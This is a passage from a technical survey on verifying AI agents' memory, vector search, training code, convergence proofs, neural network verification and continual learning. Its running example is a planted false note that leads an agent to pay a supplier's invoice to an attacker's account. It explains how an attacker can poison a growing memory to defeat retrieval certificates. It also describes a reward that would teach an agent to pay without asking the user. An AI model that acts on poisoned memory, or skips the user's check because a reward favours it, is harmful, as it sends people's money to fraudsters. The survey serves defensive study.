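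RobustRAG's certificate can apply to an agent's memory, because its proof holds for any one question if at most *k*′ of the retrieved passages are corrupt, however they got into the store. Sharma argues that neither certificate applies because both assume a fixed collection with a known number of poisoned documents, but RobustRAG's proof does not need that assumption. However, it is hard to justify any value of *k*′ for a growing memory. The owner of a fixed collection can inspect it once, and a search engine makes it difficult to push many false pages to the top. But an agent may save a new note in every session, so an attacker can keep adding entries until more than *k*′ of the retrieved passages are corrupt.

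SMSR has the same weakness because its bound also depends on the number of poisoned candidates. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. Per-user limits don't help much if the agent reads ten of the attacker's web pages and saves ten notes on behalf of one honest user. An attacker could try to avoid the duplicate check by varying the wording.

Agent memory also lacks the repetition that voting needs. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can answer reliably from the passages alone unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Many websites may repeat a news story, but the user types Harlow's account number once, and consolidation merges any duplicates. An agent also cannot rely on rank as Shen and colleagues do. They assume that a search engine places trustworthy pages higher, whereas a memory ranked by similarity may put the attacker's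 note first.

### Proving that a search ran correctly

Comparing a request with every entry becomes slow in a large store, so most vector databases (stores built for embeddings) use approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each entry to others with similar embeddings. The search starts at a fixed entry and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the request, but it can miss the closest entry. Its accuracy, called recall, is the share of the true *k* closest entries that it returns.

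A company that rents a vector database cannot easily tell whether the provider stopped a search early to save money or searched an old copy of the data. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a scheme as secure if an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a result that passes the scheme's check but differs from what the agreed algorithm would return.

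The simplest method that meets this definition uses a Merkle tree like those that protect logs. The provider sends every entry the search visited, with fingerprints proving that each belongs to the index, and the customer repeats the search on those entries. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the provider had to send 77.6 megabytes per question, 93 per cent of it embeddings. Zhou and colleagues' method replaces the embeddings with short cryptographic commitments and a proof that the distances are correct, which cuts data transfer time by up to 99.2 per cent.

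*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the customer that the search was correct without revealing anything else about the index. For a million embeddings, the system produces a proof in 0.8 seconds, and the customer checks it in 40 milliseconds. For 100 million, producing the proof takes 2.0 seconds.

These proofs cover individual searches. They would expose a provider that cut a search short to leave out the user's entry, but not one that built the index so that the search never reaches that entry. Avramov and colleagues guarantee the result only for the index the provider committed to, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the data's owner built the index honestly. As with signed logs, a search can still return a false note with a valid proof.

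Frequent changes add another difficulty. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that searches over numbered snapshots of a database were run correctly, using an index that groups similar entries into lists. After an update, the operator has to rebuild the fixed-size lists and publish a new commitment. An agent that saves notes throughout the day would have to repeat these steps after every note or search a snapshot that lacks the newest ones, perhaps including the user's correction of Harlow's account. The application must also decide which snapshot is current, to prevent a rollback attack. *V3DB* also leaves the embedding of the request outside the proof, so memcp's padding error could have spoiled the search even though every proof was valid.

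## Verifying the code that learns

The embedding model that ranks an agent's entries and the language model that reads them both got their weights from a training program, and an agent that keeps learning from its work goes on running one. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step the other way:

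*w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*<sub>t</sub> − α∇*L*(*w*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *L* is the loss and α is the step size. Suppose a model has a single weight and the loss is (*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>, so the gradient is 2(*w* − 3). With α at 0.1, one step takes *w* from 5 to 4.6, closer to the best value of 3.

A proof about training can establish that the code computes the intended gradient, that repeated steps converge under stated conditions, or that the model's average error on new cases is close to its error on the training data. None of these results implies that the model behaves well. If the training data include the false notice about Harlow, a program with all three guarantees can still train the model to answer 4471.

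### Gradients that are right on average

Bugs in training code are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can produce the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) mentions a model whose loss kept diverging in Theano, a training library. Its developers had to run experiments and compare other systems before they agreed that the cause was probably a bug.

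Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system, Certigrad, in Lean and proved its gradients correct. Certigrad trains models expressed as stochastic computation graphs, in which each node either computes a fixed function of earlier nodes or draws a random number whose distribution depends on them. The loss is the sum of the final nodes, averaged over all possible draws. The main example is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them.

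Calculating the exact gradient of such an average is usually impractical. Certigrad instead makes one set of random draws and estimates the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph and applies the chain rule at each node. The main theorem is that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average:

E[bprop(*g*, θ, *X*)] = ∇<sub>θ</sub> E[cost(*g*, *X*)]

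Here *g* is the graph, θ is the set of weights, *X* holds the values at the nodes after one set of draws, and cost adds up the values at the final nodes. A single estimate from an unbiased program can still be far off. If the true gradient is 3, a program that returns 1 half the time and 5 the other half is unbiased, but each estimate is off by 2. These errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas a biased program keeps pushing the weights in the same wrong direction.

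The equation holds only when its preconditions are met. For example, certain nodes must be differentiable whatever the random draws, and the integrals in the theorem must exist. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of the preconditions when their proof failed without them. They wrote a program that proves the preconditions for particular models and used it on the autoencoder.

Their example of a typical bug is a formula that a developer derives by hand to avoid a random draw. The developer wants the average of log *N*(*x*; 0, 1), the logarithm of the standard bell curve, when *x* comes from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For one variable, the correct formula and the developer's formula are:

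correct: −½(σ<sup>2</sup> + μ<sup>2</sup> + log 2π)<br>
with the bug: −½(σ<sup>2</sup> − μ<sup>2</sup> + log 2π)

If μ is 2 and σ is 1, the correct value is −3.42 and the buggy one is 0.58. A test with μ at 0 would find no difference. The autoencoder is trained to increase this quantity, which should pull μ towards 0, but the wrong sign pushes μ away from 0.

To verify the formula, the developer has to prove that it equals the integral for every μ and σ. After simplification, the remaining goal is μ<sup>2</sup> = −μ<sup>2</sup>, which is false unless μ is 0, so the proof can't be finished. The failed goal shows which term contains the error. When developing Certigrad itself, Selsam and colleagues first verified a slow version of backpropagation and then wrote a faster one that reuses intermediate results. The new code was short but had two errors, and they found both when they tried to prove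 the two versions equivalent.

The trusted base of Certigrad includes mathematical facts that its developers assumed without proof, such as the rule for differentiating an exponential. A wrong assumption makes the proofs unsound, as the wrong contract for Changes did in memcp. If a developer assumes that *x*/*x* = 1 without excluding *x* = 0, Lean will accept a proof that 0 = 1. The trusted base also includes Eigen, an unverified library that does the matrix calculations.

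Using Eigen kept Certigrad fast. Selsam and colleagues trained the autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, using two processor cores, and compared it with the same model in TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer in Certigrad. The proof adds nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, during development.

### One graph for running and proving

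Developers usually write a network in a library such as PyTorch, export it to another format, and verify the exported copy. If the export changes how the network pads its input, the proof applies to a different network from the one that runs. A padding setting of this kind caused memcp's search error.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system aimed at closing this gap. The developer writes the network once, in Lean, using commands modelled on PyTorch's. TorchLean can translate the network into a graph of basic operations, and it uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients and prove bounds on its outputs.

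TorchLean also makes the shape of each table of numbers part of its type, so code that combines incompatible shapes doesn't compile. Ordinary libraries often stretch a smaller table automatically to fit a larger one. Suppose a network gives each of three payments three risk scores and adds a separate correction to each type of score. If the code instead applies one correction to each payment, the sizes still match, so the program runs but produces wrong scores. TorchLean requires the developer to state how to stretch the table.

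The central theorem about training covers any well-formed graph of supported operations:

backprop(*G*, *x*, *s*) = (D⟦*G*⟧(*x*))<sup>T</sup> *s*

⟦*G*⟧ is the function that the graph *G* computes, D⟦*G*⟧(*x*) is the table of its derivatives at the input *x*, T swaps the table's rows and columns, and *s* sets how much each output counts. The theorem is that backpropagation returns the exact derivative, provided the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct. The proof combines these rules node by node and has to account for values that feed several later nodes. For example, *x*<sup>2</sup> + 3*x* uses *x* twice. At *x* = 2, the two uses contribute 4 and 3, so the derivative is 7, and a program that kept only the last contribution would get it wrong. Operations with a kink, such as max(0, *x*) at 0, need extra conditions.

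Unlike Certigrad's theorem, TorchLean's applies to graphs without random draws, but TorchLean covers many more kinds of network. George and colleagues ran small examples of language models, image generators and reinforcement learning. These examples show that the software can express such models, but they don't prove that the trained models behave well.

The proofs about trained networks are much smaller. One concerns a single-layer classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and for 318 of those, a checker written in Lean confirmed that changing each pixel by up to 0.02 could not alter the classifier's answer. Other examples bound the errors of networks that approximate solutions to physical equations, or check stability conditions for a small neural controller.

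Large models are trained on graphics processors. TorchLean can use these too, but the proof doesn't cover the code that runs on them. TorchLean defines the intended result of each operation in Lean, and the developers have to test or assume that the graphics code matches it.

### Real numbers and the numbers in a computer

Both gradient theorems are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Training usually uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits and can't represent numbers above about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

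Language models often need to calculate log(e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>) during training. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 99, the true answer is about 100.31. But e<sup>100</sup> is about 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>, which is too large for the 32-bit format, so the computer replaces it with infinity and returns infinity as the answer. The following formula avoids the problem by subtracting the larger number first:

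log(e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>) = *a* + log(1 + e<sup>*b*−*a*</sup>)

The two sides are equal for real numbers, so a proof about real numbers applies to both the program that works and the one that fails. The failure can also spread. Dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). If NaN enters the gradient, the next step turns the affected weights into NaN too, and further training cannot repair them.

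Rounding can also stop training without any visible error. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. If a weight is 1 and each step should add 0.00000005, the computer rounds the result back to 1 every time. After a million steps the weight is still 1, although with real numbers it would have reached 1.05. A correct proof that the method converges for real numbers would therefore not apply to this program.

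TorchLean lets a developer interpret the same graph with different kinds of numbers. Real numbers are used for theorems about gradients, and intervals for bounds on outputs. Another interpretation calculates each operation exactly and then rounds the result, which allows proofs about accumulated rounding errors. TorchLean also has a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that Lean can execute. George and colleagues proved that this definition agrees with the rounding model for basic arithmetic, as long as no infinity or NaN occurs. It remains an assumption that the actual processor matches the definition.

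Running the bit-by-bit definition is slow. In the controller example, one stage of refining the networks took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

Graphics processors also make verification harder because they may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10<sup>8</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>8</sup> is 0, but (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 is 1. Two runs of the same program on the same data can therefore end with different weights.

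### Convergence under stated conditions

Training may not reach good weights even with exact gradients. A convergence theorem gives conditions under which it does. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, August 2026) presents AutoOPT, a set of instructions and tools that an AI agent uses to find new training methods and prove that they converge.

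AutoOPT first uses numerical software to search for the best step sizes for small numbers of steps. A language model then looks for a general formula and a proof, and an agent translates the proof into Lean. The researchers approve the work along the way. For one of the new methods, Kim and colleagues proved this bound on the gradient after *N* steps:

‖∇*f*(*x*<sub>N</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup> ≤ ϖ<sup>4</sup>*L*<sup>2</sup>‖*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>★</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> / (*N* + 1)<sup>4</sup>

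Here *f* is the function to minimise, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting point and *x*<sub>★</sub> is a point where *f* is lowest. *L* now limits how quickly the gradient can change, and ϖ is a constant of about 2.622. If *L* and the distance from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>★</sub> are both 1, the gradient after 99 steps has a length of at most 0.0007. The best earlier bound on the squared length was about 1.35 times as large.

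The proof resembles an invariant argument. Kim and colleagues define a quantity *V*<sub>k</sub> for each step *k* and show that no step increases it. The starting value is at most a multiple of the squared distance to *x*<sub>★</sub>, and the final value is at least a multiple of the squared gradient. Together, these facts give the bound.

The Lean project for this method has 7,384 lines and proves ten theorems. A separate program rechecked the proofs in 109 seconds and confirmed that they use only Lean's three standard axioms. Kim and colleagues then confirmed for themselves that the formal statements match those in their paper. They used commercial language models through a $200-a-month subscription.

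The theorem requires *f* to be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where a convex function has zero gradient is a lowest point. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss. For example, the function (*w*<sup>2</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> has zero gradient at *w* = 0, where its value is 1, but it falls to 0 at *w* = 1. The method also needs the exact gradient of the whole function, whereas training programs usually estimate it from a sample of the data.

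### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, is closer to how an agent would learn from its own work. *CertRL* (2020) contains Coq proofs for two classic methods of calculating the best actions, value iteration and policy iteration. But these methods require a complete description of how the environment responds, which an agent rarely has.

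Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that two methods that learn from experience converge. One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value *q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the program updates the table:

*q*(*s*, *a*) ← *q*(*s*, *a*) + α<sub>t</sub>(*r* + γ max<sub>b</sub> *q*(*s*′, *b*) − *q*(*s*, *a*))

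The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the best estimate in the new situation is 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and α<sub>t</sub> is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.72 − 0.5) = 0.622.

According to the theorem, the table converges with probability 1 to the true values of the best possible behaviour. The conditions are:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite.
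- The program chooses its actions by a fixed rule while it learns.
- Every combination of situation and action can eventually lead to every other, without a fixed cycle.
- The step size is α<sub>t</sub> = 1/(*t* + 2)<sup>ν</sup>, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The step size has to shrink so that random variation in the experience averages out, but slowly enough that later updates can still correct a bad start. If ν is 0.8, the step size after a million updates is about 0.000016. The program then barely reacts to new experience, which suits an environment that never changes but not an agent whose suppliers change their bank accounts. The theorem also doesn't give the number of updates needed for the table to become accurate.

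Zhang formalises such results because published convergence proofs often contain errors. A peer-reviewed paper from 2012 later needed a correction because one of its main results was wrong, and the first edition of a standard textbook had a major gap. Zhang began the Lean project with no knowledge of Lean and finished it in three months of part-time work, with help from language models. About a tenth of the code, roughly 1,000 lines, proves one formula for a conditional average that a mathematician would consider straightforward.

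The conditions exclude the usual way of training language models. A table can't hold an entry for every possible text, and a model changes how it chooses actions as it learns. Zhang expects the framework to need major changes to support proofs for methods with a changing rule for choosing actions, including the policy-gradient methods common in language-model training.

Convergence to the best behaviour is only as useful as the reward that defines it. Suppose a company rewards its agent for every invoice it pays without interrupting the user. A correct program will learn to pay invoice 4471 without asking, because that is the best behaviour under this reward.

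### Error on new cases

A generalisation bound limits a model's error on cases it didn't see in training. Suppose, for example, that every payment above some unknown amount is suspicious, and a program has to learn the amount from labelled payments. It uses the largest harmless payment it has seen as its threshold, so it errs only on harmless payments larger than that. Its error rate can exceed 5 per cent only if none of the *n* training examples came from the largest harmless payments that together make up 5 per cent of all payments. The probability of this is at most 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is below 5 per cent when *n* is 59.

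*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind in Lean for decision stumps, which classify cases by comparing one number with a threshold. It also reports errors and omissions in several textbook-style accounts of the proof. A careful proof must handle cases such as many payments of exactly the same amount, where no group contains exactly 5 per cent.

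Their method also makes programs that use randomness easier to verify. Lean's functions always return the same output for the same input, so a program can't just draw a random number. Instead, Tristan and colleagues give the program an input *u*, chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and replace each draw with a calculation on *u*. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability θ becomes a function that returns heads when *u* is below θ. A theorem about probabilities then becomes a theorem about which values of *u* lead to which results. Lean had no probability library at the time, so they wrote one of about 2,500 lines.

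Neural networks need a different argument because their weights can take so many values. A simple bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

Here *b* is the number of bits that store the weights, and *m* is the number of independent training examples. The bound covers all 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible settings of the weights at once, so it holds even if the training program has bugs. With 10,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the added term is 19 percentage points. With a million weights of 16 bits each, the term is 745 points, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

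Testing on separate data gives a much smaller margin. If nobody has used the test cases to choose the weights, the term with *b* disappears, and 10,000 test cases reduce the margin to 1.2 points whatever the size of the network. In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) present MLCert, a system in which Coq checks bounds based on either training or test error. They used it for networks they had trained with TensorFlow on images of handwritten characters. MLCert can also turn a learning procedure written in Coq into an executable program.

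Better bounds for large networks are still a research topic. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes existing bounds for deep learning as typically useless, impossible to compute or limited to certain kinds of model. It proposes bounding the error of a simpler substitute model and then how often the original model disagrees with it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses formal methods to bound how much a trained model depends on the specific examples it was trained on. This gives much tighter guarantees than other sound computational methods, but the largest experiments train only a final classification layer on top of an existing language model.

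All these bounds, like the statistical certificates for whole agents, cover only the average over cases from the same source as the examples, so they don't protect against an attacker's notice about Harlow.

### Proving that a particular run took place

A company may also want to know whether its provider trained a model as agreed. Certigrad's theorem covers every run of the program but can't show that the provider used that program. A cryptographic proof of training can show this for a single run. The provider publishes fingerprints that fix the training data and the starting weights, then proves that the agreed calculation produces the final weights from them. If the proof is zero-knowledge, like the one for searches in *Atlas*, the company can check it without seeing the data.

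The two kinds of proof detect different problems:

| Problem | Proof about the training code | Cryptographic proof of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed code has a wrong sign in a gradient | Detected | Not detected |
| The provider skips half the training steps | Not detected | Detected |
| The provider adds data outside the agreed set | Not detected | Detected |
| The agreed data include the false notice about Harlow | Not detected | Not detected |

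Developers also need to prove a theorem about the code only once, however often the program runs, whereas a cryptographic proof has to cover all the arithmetic in a run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each example, so even a network with a million weights needs about 600 billion operations for one pass through 100,000 examples. The proof also has to specify how each operation rounds and the order in which the program adds numbers, because otherwise an honest provider could get different weights.

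A provider can avoid some of this work by proving a fact about the finished model instead of the run that produced it. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), the provider calculates a score from the final weights, the training data and a public random number, and proves that the calculation was correct. The score is based on sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. A low score counts as evidence that the model will do well on new cases, but the link between the score and the real error rests on experiments, so a model with a valid certificate can still have a high error rate.

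## Verifying a trained network, and why continual learning undoes the result

After training, an analyst can prove properties of the resulting network without considering the training program. The specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. For the neuron that scored suspicious payments by max(0, 2*u* − *v*), the inputs were an unusualness *u* between 0.4 and 0.6 and a familiarity *v* between 0.1 and 0.3. The score had to be above 0.4, which makes the software stop the payment.

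### Exact search and bounds

Exact methods translate the network and the condition into constraints and search for an input that violates the condition. Most of the networks they handle consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and either passes it on, if it is positive, or outputs 0. Once a solver has fixed this choice for every neuron, the remaining problem is linear and quick to solve. But 300 neurons allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, so the solver has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

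No known verification method is fast in every case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that show why. Each network encodes a logical formula from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with a single hidden layer of *c* + 2*v* neurons. Some input to the network produces an output that meets the stated conditions exactly when some assignment of true and false values to the variables satisfies the formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard.

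Bounds are cheaper. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores a range for every number in the network. If a layer computes *W**x* + *b*, *c* holds the midpoints of the input ranges and *r* holds half their widths, then the output ranges have:

centre: *W**c* + *b*<br>
radius: |*W*|*r*

Here |*W*| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. For the payment neuron, *c* is (0.5, 0.2), *r* is (0.1, 0.1), and the weights are 2 and −1. The centre is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The analyst then applies max(0, *z*) to both ends, which changes nothing here, and uses the result as the input range for the next layer.

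### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The interval rule gives the exact range for one neuron, but it can give too wide a range when neurons are combined. Suppose a second neuron computes max(0, *u* + *v*), with a range from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next layer subtracts it from the first. All the sums are positive, so the result is *u* − 2*v*, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The interval rule gives −0.4 to 0.6. Its lower limit combines the lowest value of the first neuron, which requires *u* to be 0.4, with the highest value of the second, which requires *u* to be 0.6.

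Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and can widen them again. Suppose a layer with no ReLU step turns two numbers *a* and *b* into (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Two such layers in a row return the original numbers, but the interval rule doubles the radius. After 20 layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

One remedy is to track which inputs each number came from. A zonotope does this by writing every number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the payment example, the subtraction then gives the true range of −0.2 to 0.4. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that zonotopes lose no precision in the linear part of a layer. They do lose precision at a ReLU neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative.

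Another remedy is to split the input set and bound each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. Suppose the specification requires the result of the subtraction to be at most 0.5. The interval rule fails to prove this because its upper limit is 0.6. If the analyst treats *u* from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the upper limits are 0.4 and 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting can make the answer exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

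### Aircraft collision avoidance

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks each have 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, and its five outputs stand for "no conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

Guy Katz and colleagues published ten specifications for these networks in 2017. Pham and Sun (2024) write out one of them in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*. It gives a range for each of the five inputs and requires that the network never advise "no conflict" within those ranges. In their version, the network gives the advice with the largest output. They bound the output for "no conflict" at no more than 1.7532 and the output for one of the turns at no less than 2.0411, so the network can't advise "no conflict"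 within those ranges.

The specification is useful because engineers could define the dangerous situations as ranges of five measured quantities. But the first proofs took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and specification.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses graphics processors to compute bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The table shows some of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list.

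| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of embeddings gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable in given situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay within limits, or larger inputs give larger outputs |
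| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all 150,528 input values leaves the label unchanged |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems vary only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's calculation nearly fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but their designers still had to cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

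Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One such network classified 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. For another 6.6 per cent, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A record of correct answers doesn't prove that a verifier is correct, so the verifier remains part of the trusted base unless it also supplies a proof that a simpler program can check. George and colleagues take this approach in TorchLean, which uses Lean to recheck bounds from outside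 verifiers. Rounding is another problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that zonotope methods are generally unsound for networks as they actually run, because the order of floating-point additions can vary.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers weigh every word piece against the others. These layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, so tight bounds are harder to obtain than for ReLU layers.

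*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes proven bounds on the attention in the second layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for the version with 124 million weights. With perturbations of size 0.001, the method certified 47.9 per cent of the queries, while the widely used CROWN method certified 0.2 per cent. These proofs cover what one layer attends to when its input changes very slightly, and they don't restrict the model's final output.

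Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model and then interpret in its place. They bounded how far the imitation can differ from the original when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Existing verifiers could not carry the input set through the whole model, so they built a new set at each layer from values they had observed there. As a result, the bounds for separate layers don't combine into a guarantee about the model.

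The same study shows that some plausible specifications are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the model's prediction of the next word piece changed in 21 per cent of cases. A perfect verifier would therefore refute the claim that synonyms never change the prediction.

Designers might make transformers easier to analyse by replacing their normalisation steps with fixed linear ones. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports replacing all 25 in a model of GPT-2's size, which increased the loss by only 0.0087. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes bounds on the probability of unsafe output.

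For now, a company that wants a verified check on notes like the one about Harlow could use something like the sentence classifier in the table. Its developers used a language model and other software to rewrite each sentence, computed the embeddings of the rewrites, and found the smallest box containing them. A verifier then checks the small network on that box. The proof doesn't cover the model that produced the embeddings, and the embedding of an attacker's wording may fall outside every box.

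### What each update changes

All these results assume fixed weights. In continual learning, training continues after deployment on data that arrive in sequence, and each update replaces the verified network. Suppose an update lowers the weight on *u* in the payment neuron from 2 to 1.6. The range of scores becomes 0.34 to 0.86, so some payments that the software used to stop now score below the threshold of 0.4. The old proof is still correct, but it describes a network that is no longer in use. In this example, the condition holds for any weight above 1.75. A set of weights proved safe in this way is called a certified region.

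The analyst may also be unable to repeat the old checks. The ACAS Xu specifications consist of ranges, so the analyst can recheck them without the training data. But checking a specification such as "the model still answers last year's requests correctly" requires those requests. Pham and Sun point out that developers often lack the earlier data, for instance because they got the model from another company. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) note in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that data may be too sensitive or expensive to keep. With an agent, a user may also have asked the company to delete their requests.

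A statistical certificate covers only the distribution that the test cases came from, and new data can come from a different one. An agent may have passed every test case, but if a tenth of next month's requests are of a new kind on which it always fails, its failure rate that month will be at least 10 per cent.

The agent's own actions cause part of this change. If it pays Harlow's invoice to 4471 and nobody notices the fraud, its records contain a payment that apparently succeeded. Training on those records makes the same mistake more likely. If the agent blocks every payment to new suppliers, it never collects evidence that some of them were genuine.

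Verification may take longer than the time between updates, which is five hours at Cursor. For one of the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, 1,433 of 10,000 checks ended without an answer after 1,000 seconds each. Those checks alone took almost 17 days of computing. A company would need about 80 machines to run them in five hours, and it would still have no answers for those images. It could check fewer images, but the result would then cover less.

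Finally, the specification may have to change. Pham and Sun start with a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. To verify its answer for an image of a 1, they prove that the output for 1 is larger than the output for 0. After training on 2s and 3s, the network has two more outputs, and the old condition no longer guarantees the right answer because the output for 2 or 3 could be larger still. The problem can be harder for an agent. If Harlow really changes banks, the answer "2093" becomes wrong, and a method that preserves every verified answer would preserve the mistake, so someone has to decide which old behaviour the update should keep.

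### Forgetting in a model with two weights

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. A calculation with two weights shows how new training can destroy an earlier ability.

Suppose a company's model scores payments by *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the amount is unusual and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the payee is unfamiliar. Training on unusual payments to unfamiliar payees, which should score 1, gave it the weights (0.5, 0.5). The company then trains the model only on unusual payments to familiar payees, which should score 0. In these examples *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0, so the gradient for *w*<sub>2</sub> is zero and only *w*<sub>1</sub> changes. The weights become (0, 0.5).

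The model now handles the new cases perfectly, but its score for the old ones has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the software stops payments that score above 0.7, it no longer stops the old ones. Training on both kinds of payment together would have found the weights (0, 1), which handle both.

A large network has many more weights, but its tasks also share them. In Pham and Sun's experiments with networks for aircraft advice, digits, photographs and census data, ordinary continual-learning methods often failed to preserve properties that held before retraining.

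### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch and colleagues ask what an algorithm would need in order never to forget. After each task, the algorithm keeps the current weights and any other information it chooses to store. A criterion determines whether given weights are good enough for a task. If SAT<sub>i</sub> is the set of weights that meet the criterion for task *i*, the algorithm must satisfy:

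θ<sub>t</sub> ∈ SAT<sub>1</sub> ∩ SAT<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ SAT<sub>t</sub>

Here θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after task *t*. In the payment example, SAT<sub>1</sub> is the line *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1, SAT<sub>2</sub> is the line *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0, and they cross at (0, 1).

After the first task, every point on the first line is still acceptable. The next task could require *w*<sub>1</sub> to be 0, 0.3 or any other value, and each value selects a different point. So an algorithm that must succeed whichever task comes next has to retain the whole line, not just the point (0.5, 0.5). Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More exactly, they group weights that perform equally well on every possible task, and the algorithm must be able to recover at least one member of each group that the tasks so far allow. Here the algorithm can store the equation of the line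 instead of every example, even if the first task contained a thousand payments.

The theorem assumes that future tasks can be varied enough to single out any of these groups. Such tasks can contradict each other, and then no weights satisfy them all. Taken literally, the definition requires success even then, so it makes sense only for algorithms that succeed whenever a solution exists.

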